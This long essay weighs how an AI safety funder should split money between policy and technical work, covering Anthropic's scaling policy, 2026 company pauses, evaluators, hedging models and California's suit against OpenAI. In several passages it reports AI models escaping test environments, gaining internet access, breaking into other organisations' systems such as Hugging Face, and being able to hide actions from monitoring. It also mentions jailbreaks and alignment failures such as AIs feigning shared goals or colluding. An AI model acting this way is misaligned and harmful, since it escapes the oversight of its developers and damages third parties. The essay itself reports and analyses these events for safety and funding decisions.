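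In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on responsible scaling policies, which cost a funder much less than a board seat. Under such a policy, a company states in advance what protections each dangerous capability would require. Karnofsky describes the aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Companies would hurry to build the protections because falling short of their own standard would be embarrassing. Legislators could copy whatever worked, and the industry might come to agree on what was dangerous.

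Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that these policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The strongest argument for drafting voluntary policies is that they may shape binding laws, even though a company can abandon its own policy.

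Karnofsky's best example of the policy's effect inside Anthropic is the work to prevent people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons through jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic had to build filters, run them cheaply on every product, handle complaints from customers the filters wrongly blocked, and make partner companies use them. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. He is not sure the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the policy drew security staff towards a few conspicuous measures and away from routine ones.

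Karnofsky's account is well informed, but he has a stake in the policy. He began advising Anthropic on it about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite that removed its best-known promise.

#### Dropping the commitment to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer pauses and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

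Karnofsky's two further reasons concern the next level, where the old policy implied protecting Anthropic's models from government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

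His other reason is that a company may stop being able to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping with weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone then would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

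METR's 2023 blueprint let a company continue if its rivals were racing ahead, but the company would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that wording was too strong, and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Many outsiders had understood the promise differently. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

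For a funder, the timing of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise matters more than whether the decision was right, though Karnofsky may well be right that a long pause by one company would do little good. Anthropic dropped the promise when its leaders could foresee having to keep it, which is when such a promise is supposed to be useful. Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, but the flaw he describes at greatest length is that keeping the promise would have required too great a sacrifice.

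Anthropic replaced it with public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and with risk reports on its models every three to six months. Outsiders review some of these reports. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, the power to approve the reviewers. The trust can also appoint four of the seven directors. But it is a weaker check than it first appears, because NPR reports that the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

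### Pauses and shelved releases in 2026

The year's incidents tested whether companies would act without a binding promise. Meta and Google followed OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU describes how the cases came to light. One victim detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Google reported break-ins from May only in September, after a newspaper asked about them. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The companies were therefore fairly bad at noticing what their systems had done, though some searched hard once they had a reason to.

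They did respond, as the main examples show. Anthropic also paused some of its training after the summer incidents.

| Month | Company | Action | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
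| September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers had raised concerns |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's training pauses followed failures of its own security. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to the escape, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) traces the September pause to a configuration error. During the second pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed previously unknown flaws they found. This was a sensible response to a failure, but it is weaker evidence of self-restraint than the decision to shelve Astra, a product OpenAI could have sold.

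These pauses are still evidence against the idea that no company will slow down alone. In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI said it had paused in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The competitive harm was probably modest, since the pause lasted less than a month.

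#### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on the same day. He said the company would use the time to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, and that it might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

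The timing suggests outside pressure. Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares. But Anthropic had already published plans in October for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The protests may have affected the date more than the direction, although the October plans came after Coxon's resignation.

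Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the delay was announced. If investors liked the delay, the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if they opposed one. Legal experts told NPR that shareholder pressure could distort this kind of decision.

The size of Anthropic's concession is easier to judge than its motive. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days, less than a quarter of his minimum. Its six-week delay is also shorter than the two to nine months that Greenblatt's Plan C requires from a leading company.

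"Pacing" can also mean going faster than before. Using a driving analogy, Amodei told CNBC that AI had made it possible to go 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic might choose to go only 90, which would still be 50% faster than the old speed. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR recently found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

By the end of November, both companies were asking for limits that would also bind their rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed testers to decide whether a developer may proceed. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan doesn't name anyone to check compliance or set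 a penalty for breaking the agreement. If the companies mean what they say about competition, even very successful work inside them can achieve only so much without policy work.

### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators can see some of what employees see without depending on the company for their careers. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

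Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's. The main limit of this arrangement is that the evaluators see only what the company lets them see and cannot order it to do anything. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the law to require embedded evaluators. Until it does, a company can end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient, though it may hesitate if the evaluators are free to say publicly that it sent them away.

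For the foundation, paying evaluators is probably the most practical form of company-based work. A few million dollars is a lot to a group of evaluators but almost nothing to a frontier developer. The money also doesn't help anyone build a more capable model, though the evaluations could reassure a company enough to release one it would otherwise have held back.

### Does helping a careful company speed up the race?

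Many critics of working through AI companies think it speeds up the AI race. Amodei defends it with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. On his account, a careful company can improve its rivals by competing with them for staff.

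Amodei concedes that setting an example works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to set an example makes others race too, and that the example is still far from good enough. Amodei also grants that setting an example works to some extent from second place, which weakens the argument for staying in front.

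Greenblatt's estimates give a rough idea of how much acceleration would be too much. If helping a company made dangerous systems arrive sooner and so added one percentage point of takeover risk, it would have to shift four percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C to offset that, since each point shifted lowers the risk by 0.25 points. That is a lot to expect from one employee or grant, but an employee also adds far less than a point of risk.

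The usual reply is that the company will exist and compete whether or not any particular person helps it. This is fairly convincing for a junior safety researcher, whose absence would hardly slow the company, but less so for someone whose talent would make the models much better, or for early investors in a company that might otherwise have failed.

Critics also think that safety-minded people give companies legitimacy they haven't earned. The signatories of the MisAnthropic statement accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while lobbying for rules that benefit it. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that CAIS has accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York, despite its public support for stronger oversight. If that is true, Anthropic's reputation for safety could do harm, because legislators may trust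 a company's objections more when they think it cares about safety.

Legitimacy can also pass from a company to the safety measures it adopts, as Open Philanthropy hoped in 2017. A regulator can more easily require a precaution that a leading company already takes, and the spread of scaling policies into law is evidence that this happens. The objection is therefore strongest against endorsing a company as a whole and weakest against working on a specific protection that others could copy or a legislature could require.

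### Personal and financial ties

Outsiders find it harder to trust these judgements because the people who make them often know each other well. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, both of whom advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. Readers who know about such ties can discount a funder's opinion of a company, but they can't know by how much.

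Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety organisations, and that this discourages those organisations from criticising the company. The funding claim looks wrong for 2026, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and building the field.

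Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Just after the listing, each held a stake worth more than $20 billion, which puts the pledges at more than $112 billion at that price. If 2 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be more than twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Organisations that hope to receive some of this money already have a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

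The researcher would face the same conflict more personally. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, although the holdings are surely very uneven and new staff will get much less. If she joins a company that pays her partly in shares, her savings will depend on its share price, while her job may require her to recommend delaying its products. She could ask for more of her pay in cash, and the foundation could ask its advisers which AI companies they hold shares in before taking their advice.

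## Hedging when the quality of institutions is unknown

An investor who puts all her savings into one company may lose her house, so she spreads them over many companies, even if she gives up some expected return. The hypothetical foundation has less reason to diversify. If it spends $10 million on a policy that no government adopts, it wastes the money but loses nothing comparable to a house. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky gave this as the reason Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, meaning that it valued a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives as highly as saving ten for certain.

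A risk-neutral donor seems to have no reason to hedge, that is, to spread her effort so that some of it does good however an unknown turns out. The forum entry *Philanthropic diversification* gives the usual argument, which it traces to a 1997 piece by Landsburg. If a donor's first dollar does the most good at one charity, so does every later dollar she gives. Tomasik (2013) adds that splitting a donation between two charities always lowers the expected good unless both do exactly the same good per dollar.

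The argument depends on the millionth dollar doing as much good as the first. Large gifts to a small field usually have diminishing returns, and when they do, even a donor who is indifferent to risk should spread her money.

### A two-state example

Suppose for now that the foundation is the only funder and that institutions will turn out either adequate or inadequate. The table shows how much good its whole budget would do in each case, using invented numbers in arbitrary units.

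| | All policy work | All technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions are adequate | 8 | 6 |
| Institutions are inadequate | 1 | 4 |

Both kinds of work lose value if institutions are inadequate, but policy work loses much more, because companies will adopt some safety methods for their own reasons. This example adds the two kinds of work together, while the model of baseline action and responsiveness makes each depend on the other.

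If the chance of adequacy is p, policy work is worth 1 + 7p on average and technical work is worth 4 + 2p. These are equal at 60 per cent, so with constant returns the foundation should spend everything on technical work below that point and everything on policy above it. A foundation that thought institutions were slightly more likely than not to be adequate, say 55 per cent, would still spend nothing on policy. The switch is abrupt, but a wrong choice near 60 per cent loses little value. At 61 per cent, policy is worth 5.27 and technical work 5.22, so a foundation that chose technical work would lose about 1 per cent.

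Now suppose that returns diminish, and multiply each value by the square root of the share of the budget spent on it. A quarter of the budget then does half as much good as the whole. The best split is the one at which the last dollar does equal good on each side, which gives a policy share of

(1 + 7p)² / [(1 + 7p)² + (4 + 2p)²]

| Chance of adequacy | Average value, all policy | Average value, all technical | Best policy share | Average value, best split |
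|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 23% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 45% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 5.6 | 58% | 8.7 |

The foundation now funds both kinds of work at all three levels of confidence. It also doesn't need a very precise estimate of the chance that institutions are adequate. Splitting the money evenly would lose about 4 per cent of the possible value when that chance is 20 per cent, and less than 1 per cent when it is 50 or 80 per cent. Putting everything into policy when the chance is 20 per cent would lose more than half of the possible value.

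In this example, a cautious donor would diversify less than a risk-neutral one, so caution does not explain this spread. A foundation that mainly wanted to avoid a poor result would try to do as much good as possible if institutions proved inadequate, which means putting only 6 per cent into policy. At even odds, a foundation that maximises expected good puts in 45 per cent. It does slightly worse if institutions are inadequate (3.6 units against 4.1) but much better if they are adequate.

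### How quickly returns diminish

The square root is a convenient choice, but nobody has measured how fast returns diminish in AI safety. Two rough guesses about philanthropy suggest a range. Karnofsky thought that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year in causes such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million. If each tenfold increase in money multiplies the good done by the same factor, his lower figure implies a factor of about 6.7.

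| Good done by ten times the money | Best policy share, 20% chance of adequacy | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (constant returns) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 6.7 times (from Tomasik's lower figure) | 3% | 35% | 72% |
| 3.2 times (the square root) | 23% | 45% | 58% |
| 2 times (Karnofsky's guess) | 30% | 46% | 56% |

The faster returns diminish, the closer the best split is to even and the less the foundation's opinion of institutions matters. Two people who agree about how competent governments are could therefore still disagree about whether to hedge, if they expect returns to diminish at different rates.

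Karnofsky's guess is closer to the foundation's question, since Tomasik was thinking about one donor's money spread over hundreds of charities. But it dates from 2016, when the AI safety field was tiny and could absorb much less money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that funding still falls well short of the opportunities in its focus areas. Returns probably diminish more slowly now than in 2016, so a strong opinion about institutions would matter more.

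### Policy projects that fail together

Spreading money within policy work gives less protection than it seems to. If ministers ignore warnings about AI, they will probably ignore all ten groups the foundation pays to warn them.

Suppose institutions have a 50 per cent chance of being adequate, and each policy grant has a 50 per cent chance of success if they are and a 5 per cent chance if they are not. Each grant then has a 27.5 per cent chance of success overall. If ten such grants were independent, all ten would fail about 4 per cent of the time. But they all depend on the same institutions, so the chance that all ten fail is 30 per cent.

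The expected number of successes is 2.75 either way. A risk-neutral funder should therefore ignore the correlation if each success does the same amount of good regardless of the others. It should take the correlation into account if one success would be nearly enough, for example if ten groups are all trying to get some government to require safety tests.

In that case the best set of grants may not consist of the best individual grants. Suppose the foundation could also make technical grants that each have a 20 per cent chance of preventing the same harm, however competent institutions are. Each technical grant is less likely to prevent the harm than a policy grant. But if the technical grants succeed or fail independently, ten of them would all fail only 11 per cent of the time, and eight of them with two policy grants would all fail slightly less than 10 per cent of the time.

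The foundation can make the outcomes of its policy grants less correlated by funding work in several places. Brussels may enforce its law while Washington does nothing. Coefficient Giving's post *help us find founders for new ai safety projects* lists policy development and advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps for which the funder has few good applications. But governments influence each other. The White House helped kill Utah's bill, so the outcomes of grants in Utah and Washington were not independent.

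#### Technical methods can fail together too

The calculation above favored technical work by assuming that technical grants were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time and are independent, they will all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, they will all fail together a tenth of the time, which is ten times as often as a single safeguard that fails once in a hundred times.

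Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as an AI pretending to share its developer's goals, or several AIs colluding. Three methods with a low alignment tax share almost all their weaknesses: training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, avoids most of these weaknesses. So does iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one. Both would impose a high alignment tax, so they fail if developers are unwilling to accept it.

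If institutions are inadequate, developers will probably use only the methods with a low alignment tax, which are the ones most likely to fail together. This weakens technical work as a hedge against bad institutions. A foundation that funds research on Scientist AI is partly betting on adequate institutions, much as it would be with a policy grant. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to accept a high alignment tax than companies that fear falling behind.

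Dung and Mai's most useful suggestion for a foundation that expects little from institutions is to combine AI debate with representation engineering, both of which have moderate costs. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal signals that go with a concept such as honesty and then alter them. Dung and Mai think the two methods clearly share only one weakness, which is that a model may learn the wrong lesson from its training and behave badly in new situations. They also think researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the other methods do.

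These classifications are theoretical, and their source describes them as "highly exploratory". Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, so the combination may fail for reasons the comparison leaves out. But the general advice to ask what else would fail at the same time applies to any set of grants.

### Work that pays in both states

Some projects would help whether or not institutions are adequate. Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how AI will go well and that it tries to support work that seems "robustly good across many different futures".

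A risk-neutral foundation should give this steadiness no extra weight. If a steady project is worth 4 units in both states of the example, technical work is at least as good in each state, so with constant returns the foundation should never choose the steady project. If the project were worth 5 units in both states, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of adequacy was below 50 per cent. With square-root returns, even the project worth 4 units would deserve about a quarter of the budget at even odds, but only because the first money spent on any option does the most good.

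Evaluations of AI models are plausibly useful whether or not regulators are competent. A competent regulator could use the results to block a dangerous release. Without one, a developer can still use them to fix its own systems, as OpenAI says it did after METR and Redwood's review. Evaluations are less useful if the developer ignores the findings, and they may do harm if they make the developer too confident that its systems are safe.

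Public data on AI incidents and capabilities could similarly help several groups. The European Commission was trying to do its job but learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press, so a reliable public record would have helped it. Where officials are not trying, voters, journalists and investors can use the same record to pressure them or the companies.

Training people may be the most flexible of the three, because a person can change jobs after learning more about how institutions behave, whereas a treaty proposal is of little use if no government wants a treaty. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first group under that name had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80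 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, including at large companies and government institutes.

That record shows that one grant can supply staff for all three kinds of work. It is weaker evidence of how many people MATS brought into the field. The programme accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and people that capable and interested might well have found jobs in AI safety anyway.

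### Breadth-first plans

The blogger Michael Dickens makes a related case against relying on a single path. In *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, he calls a plan depth-first if it is a chain of steps that each depend on some condition, so the whole plan fails if one condition is false. A breadth-first plan has several actions that depend on different conditions, so some can still work if others fail.

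His example of a depth-first plan is the one Google published in April 2025, which he considered the best from any leading AI company. He lists eight conditions that it needs, including these:

- AI capabilities improve without large, unexpected jumps.
- Tests can reveal dangerous abilities before it is too late to respond.
- AI that is useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to human survival.
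- Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.

The last of these is a bet on Google being an adequate institution. If the eight conditions were independent and each were 90 per cent likely, there would be only a 43 per cent chance that all eight held.

The conditions probably aren't independent, which makes a chain safer. If slow progress in AI made all eight true together, the plan's chance of success could be close to 90 per cent. Dickens notes in passing that the joint probability of the conditions matters, not their number. Correlation has the opposite effect on a set of backups. Three independent plans that each work half the time give an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one works, but if they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A plan with three branches that all need a cooperative US government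 therefore offers less protection than one with three independent branches.

One reader asked what a breadth-first plan could look like. The reader thought that no plan would save anyone if a single training run could produce a vastly superhuman AI without warning, and that otherwise people would have to build a series of AIs, each of which reliably aligned the next. This is too strong, because a halt to large training runs doesn't depend on such a series. Still, the objection suggests that many plans that look different share a few conditions.

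#### The cost of spreading too thinly

Spreading money across many projects can also leave some with too little to be useful. The square root in the two-state example makes the first dollar spent on anything extremely valuable, but real projects often need a minimum sum before they can do anything. A policy group that needs an expert in AI law, for example, must have enough money to hire one. Tomasik points out that seed money may decide whether a new organisation gets started, which makes it far more important than later donations.

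Suppose the foundation could fund one plan with a 60 per cent chance of success or divide the same money equally among three independent plans. Dividing it is better only if each plan has at least a 26 per cent chance on a third of the money. If each plan needs most of the money to have any real chance, all three will be too small to work. If instead the plans would all fail in the same conditions, dividing the money helps only if each still has a 60 per cent chance, which is very unlikely.

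Someone also has to find and check every additional project. Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects. Coefficient Giving has an interest in making the job sound important, but the CEO's letter describes the same shortage. It also says a new grantee takes far more work per dollar than an existing one at first, though it may bring greater benefits later.

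This is a good reply to a foundation that would give $500,000 to each of twenty new groups. It works less well against most of what Dickens proposes, because he mainly asks people to write better plans. He wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and governments to require plans for a range of scenarios, such as different speeds of AI progress. Writing a fallback plan is much cheaper than paying a team to carry it out. He also thinks breadth matters most at the top level, so a funder could back two or three quite different strategies properly without adding backups inside each one.

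### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy spread its money for a broader reason, which it called worldview diversification. Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and said Open Philanthropy would put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

He began with the case against hedging. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's own estimates implied that campaigns against battery cages could give a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about a cent. The campaigns would therefore be 10,000 times better for someone who valued the two years equally, but worthless for someone who thought chickens didn't matter. With a gap this large, a risk-neutral donor might back the campaigns even if she thought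 the view favouring them was only 1 per cent likely to be right.

Karnofsky's main reply was diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and that giving any one of them ten times the money does only twice as much good. If a standard grant to an ordinary worldview does 1 unit of good, putting all ten grants into the best one does 10 units, while giving one grant to each does 14.

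He also imagined that people with different values might agree, before knowing who would be rich, that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, this would make the rich person at most 50 per cent worse off by her own values, while the others would gain a great deal. His practical reasons included keeping staff who understood several causes, in case Open Philanthropy changed its mind, and being useful to a wider range of donors.

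Only some of this applies to the choice between policy and technical work. Whether governments will act competently is mostly a question of fact, so the agreement among people with different values has little bearing on it. The arguments about diminishing returns and keeping expertise apply much more directly. A foundation that closed its policy programme because it was pessimistic about governments one year would need years to rebuild it.

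Karnofsky did not take the approach to mean dividing money equally. He also thought it unsuitable for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for someone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Kokotajlo's estimates may come close to supporting that confidence, since he thinks alignment research under Plan D is very unlikely to succeed. Someone who shared his estimates would have less reason to hedge than Greenblatt does.

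### The field's portfolio and one person's

The analysis so far has assumed that the foundation is the only funder, but Coefficient Giving's expected spending on AI safety in 2026 is a hundred times the foundation's budget, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running list of donors. The best split is therefore a target for the whole field rather than for the foundation's own grants, as in the baseline and responsiveness model.

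Suppose all other funders together spend $1 billion, 20 per cent of it on policy. In the two-state example, if institutions have an even chance of being adequate, the next dollar does 1.8 times as much good in policy as in technical work. Even if that chance is only 20 per cent, policy is slightly better, because the field should spend 23 per cent on it. The foundation's $10 million would raise the policy share by less than a percentage point, so the foundation should give all of it to policy in either case. If the field already spent 30 per cent on policy, a foundation that put the chance of adequacy at 20 per cent should give everything to technical work. Funding only one kind of work looks reckless, but it makes the field as a whole better hedged in these cases.

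*Doing good together*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recommends much the same reasoning to individuals. They should list the best opportunities open to everyone who shares their aims, work out how the group should ideally divide itself among those opportunities, and then ask how they can bring the group closest to that division. One result is that people should specialise more, because if everybody keeps their options open, the group ends up with many generalists and few experts, even though it needs experts in both chip security and European law.

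People can sometimes do more good by specialising in something other than what they do best. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, Dave would do 1 unit of good in research and 4 in outreach, while Carlie would do 2 in research and 7 in outreach. If Dave does outreach and Carlie does research, they do 6 units in total. If they swap, they do 8, even though Dave is worse at research than at outreach and worse at research than Carlie.

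For the researcher with three job offers, this is a reason to take the government fellowship if many people could replace her in the laboratory and almost nobody with her training wants to work in government. She doesn't need to spend a third of her career on each kind of work to hedge against bad institutions, because other people can cover the rest. But the argument works only if other people adjust. If nobody would take the laboratory post in her place, she should compare the jobs by how much good she would do in each. She also has to be able to do the government job reasonably well, since the example assumes that Dave can do research at all.

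Small donors can similarly leave the hedging to others and look for what large funders have missed. In *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, writing in a personal capacity, argues that small gifts do more than replace money a major donor would have given anyway. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes a similar case for new donors, who can support areas and organisations that its main donor does not fund. The 2026 post *we need unhobbled donors* adds that small donors can act quickly, before a large amount of new money arrives. Its author, who works on AI safety communications and policy and so may benefit from the donations, is less confident about the size of the effect than about the need to give early.

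The threshold problem doesn't change this advice much. *On not diversifying charity* raises the possibility that a gift is worthless unless it lets a charity afford another project. If the next project costs $100,000, a $1,000 gift has roughly a 1% chance of completing the sum and making the whole project possible. On average the small gift does as much good per dollar as a large one, so a donor who doesn't mind the risk can still give it all to one group.

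Having more funders also hedges against funders' mistakes. If one organisation supplies most of the money, its misjudgments about governments affect every part of the field. The post *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* argues for several independent large funders, although it acknowledges that AI safety already has others, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These funders reduce the problem only if they reach their own conclusions instead of following Coefficient Giving's.

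When donors try to fill funding gaps, each can end up waiting in the hope that another will pay, while the charity's leaders spend months raising money. 80,000 Hours suggests that donors interested in the same project each cover a share in proportion to their total giving, with no donor supplying more than half of the charity's budget. Alternatively, a donor who finds a project that is clearly good enough can fund it at once, without comparing it to everything else. This approach suits the foundation if it knows one policy area well, since it can then fund a small group there before a larger funder has had time to look.

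## The value of finding out before committing

Before dividing its money, the foundation could pay someone to study how governments and companies are likely to behave, or it could wait and watch them. The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect it to improve her decision. Leaving aside the money and time spent getting the information, its value is never negative, because she can ignore what she learns. It is zero if nothing she might learn would change her choice.

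Suppose, in the two-state example, that institutions are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and that the good done grows with the square root of spending. Without more information, the foundation puts 45 per cent of its budget into policy and expects 6.73 units of good. If it knew that institutions were adequate, it would put 64 per cent into policy and achieve 10 units. If it knew they were inadequate, it would put 6 per cent into policy and achieve 4.12. Knowing in advance would therefore yield an average of 7.06 units, 5 per cent more than committing without the information. The foundation could spend about 9 per cent of its budget, or $900,000, on finding out and still break even.

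Research on institutions will never give certainty. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. A favourable result raises the chance that institutions are adequate from 50 to 80 per cent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 20 per cent. The study is worth about 3 per cent of the budget.

| | No information | Study that is right 80% of the time | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
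| Square-root returns | 6.73 | 6.83 (+1.6%) | 7.06 (+5%) |
| Constant returns | 5.0 | 5.5 (+10%) | 6.0 (+20%) |

Information is worth much more with constant returns because the foundation puts its whole budget into one kind of work, and a favourable study moves all of it. A foundation that splits its budget has less to gain, because its split already does 9.8 units of good out of a possible 10 if institutions are adequate and loses only about half a unit if they are not. A study is most useful to a foundation that is unsure about institutions but still funds only one kind of work. Even then, with constant returns and even odds, a study that was right less than 60 per cent of the time would be worthless, because technical work would remain the better choice whatever the result.

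The study's value to the foundation also depends on how other funders spend their money. If they already spend $1 billion, 20 per cent of it on policy, the foundation should fund only policy whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing to it. But 3 per cent of the whole field's budget is about $30 million, so the same study could be well worth buying if every funder acted on it. Small funders have little reason to pay for such research on their own, and whoever pays for it should publish it.

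### Signs that institutions are adequate

An event is strong evidence about whether institutions are adequate only if it is much more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose a state would sue a developer after a public accident 80 per cent of the time if its institutions were adequate and 60 per cent of the time if they were not. A lawsuit would then raise the chance of adequacy only from 50 to 57 per cent. If the state did not sue, the chance would fall from 50 to 33 per cent, a bigger change.

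On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state had something to lose by suing. AI had attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California that year, about half of it connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A government that only wanted to appear active would probably have sued a company in an industry that mattered less to its budget.

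The suit's legal basis is less encouraging. Bonta relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53, the state's AI safety law, did not cover the attack. The governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. So California had an official willing to act and a legislature that had tried to give him a better law, but he had to sue without one.

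The penalties are also small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He says there were 80 known incidents, so OpenAI would owe $200,000 if a court counted each as one violation. The suit would also force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely, which matters far more. A court order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would be good evidence of adequacy, but it could take years.

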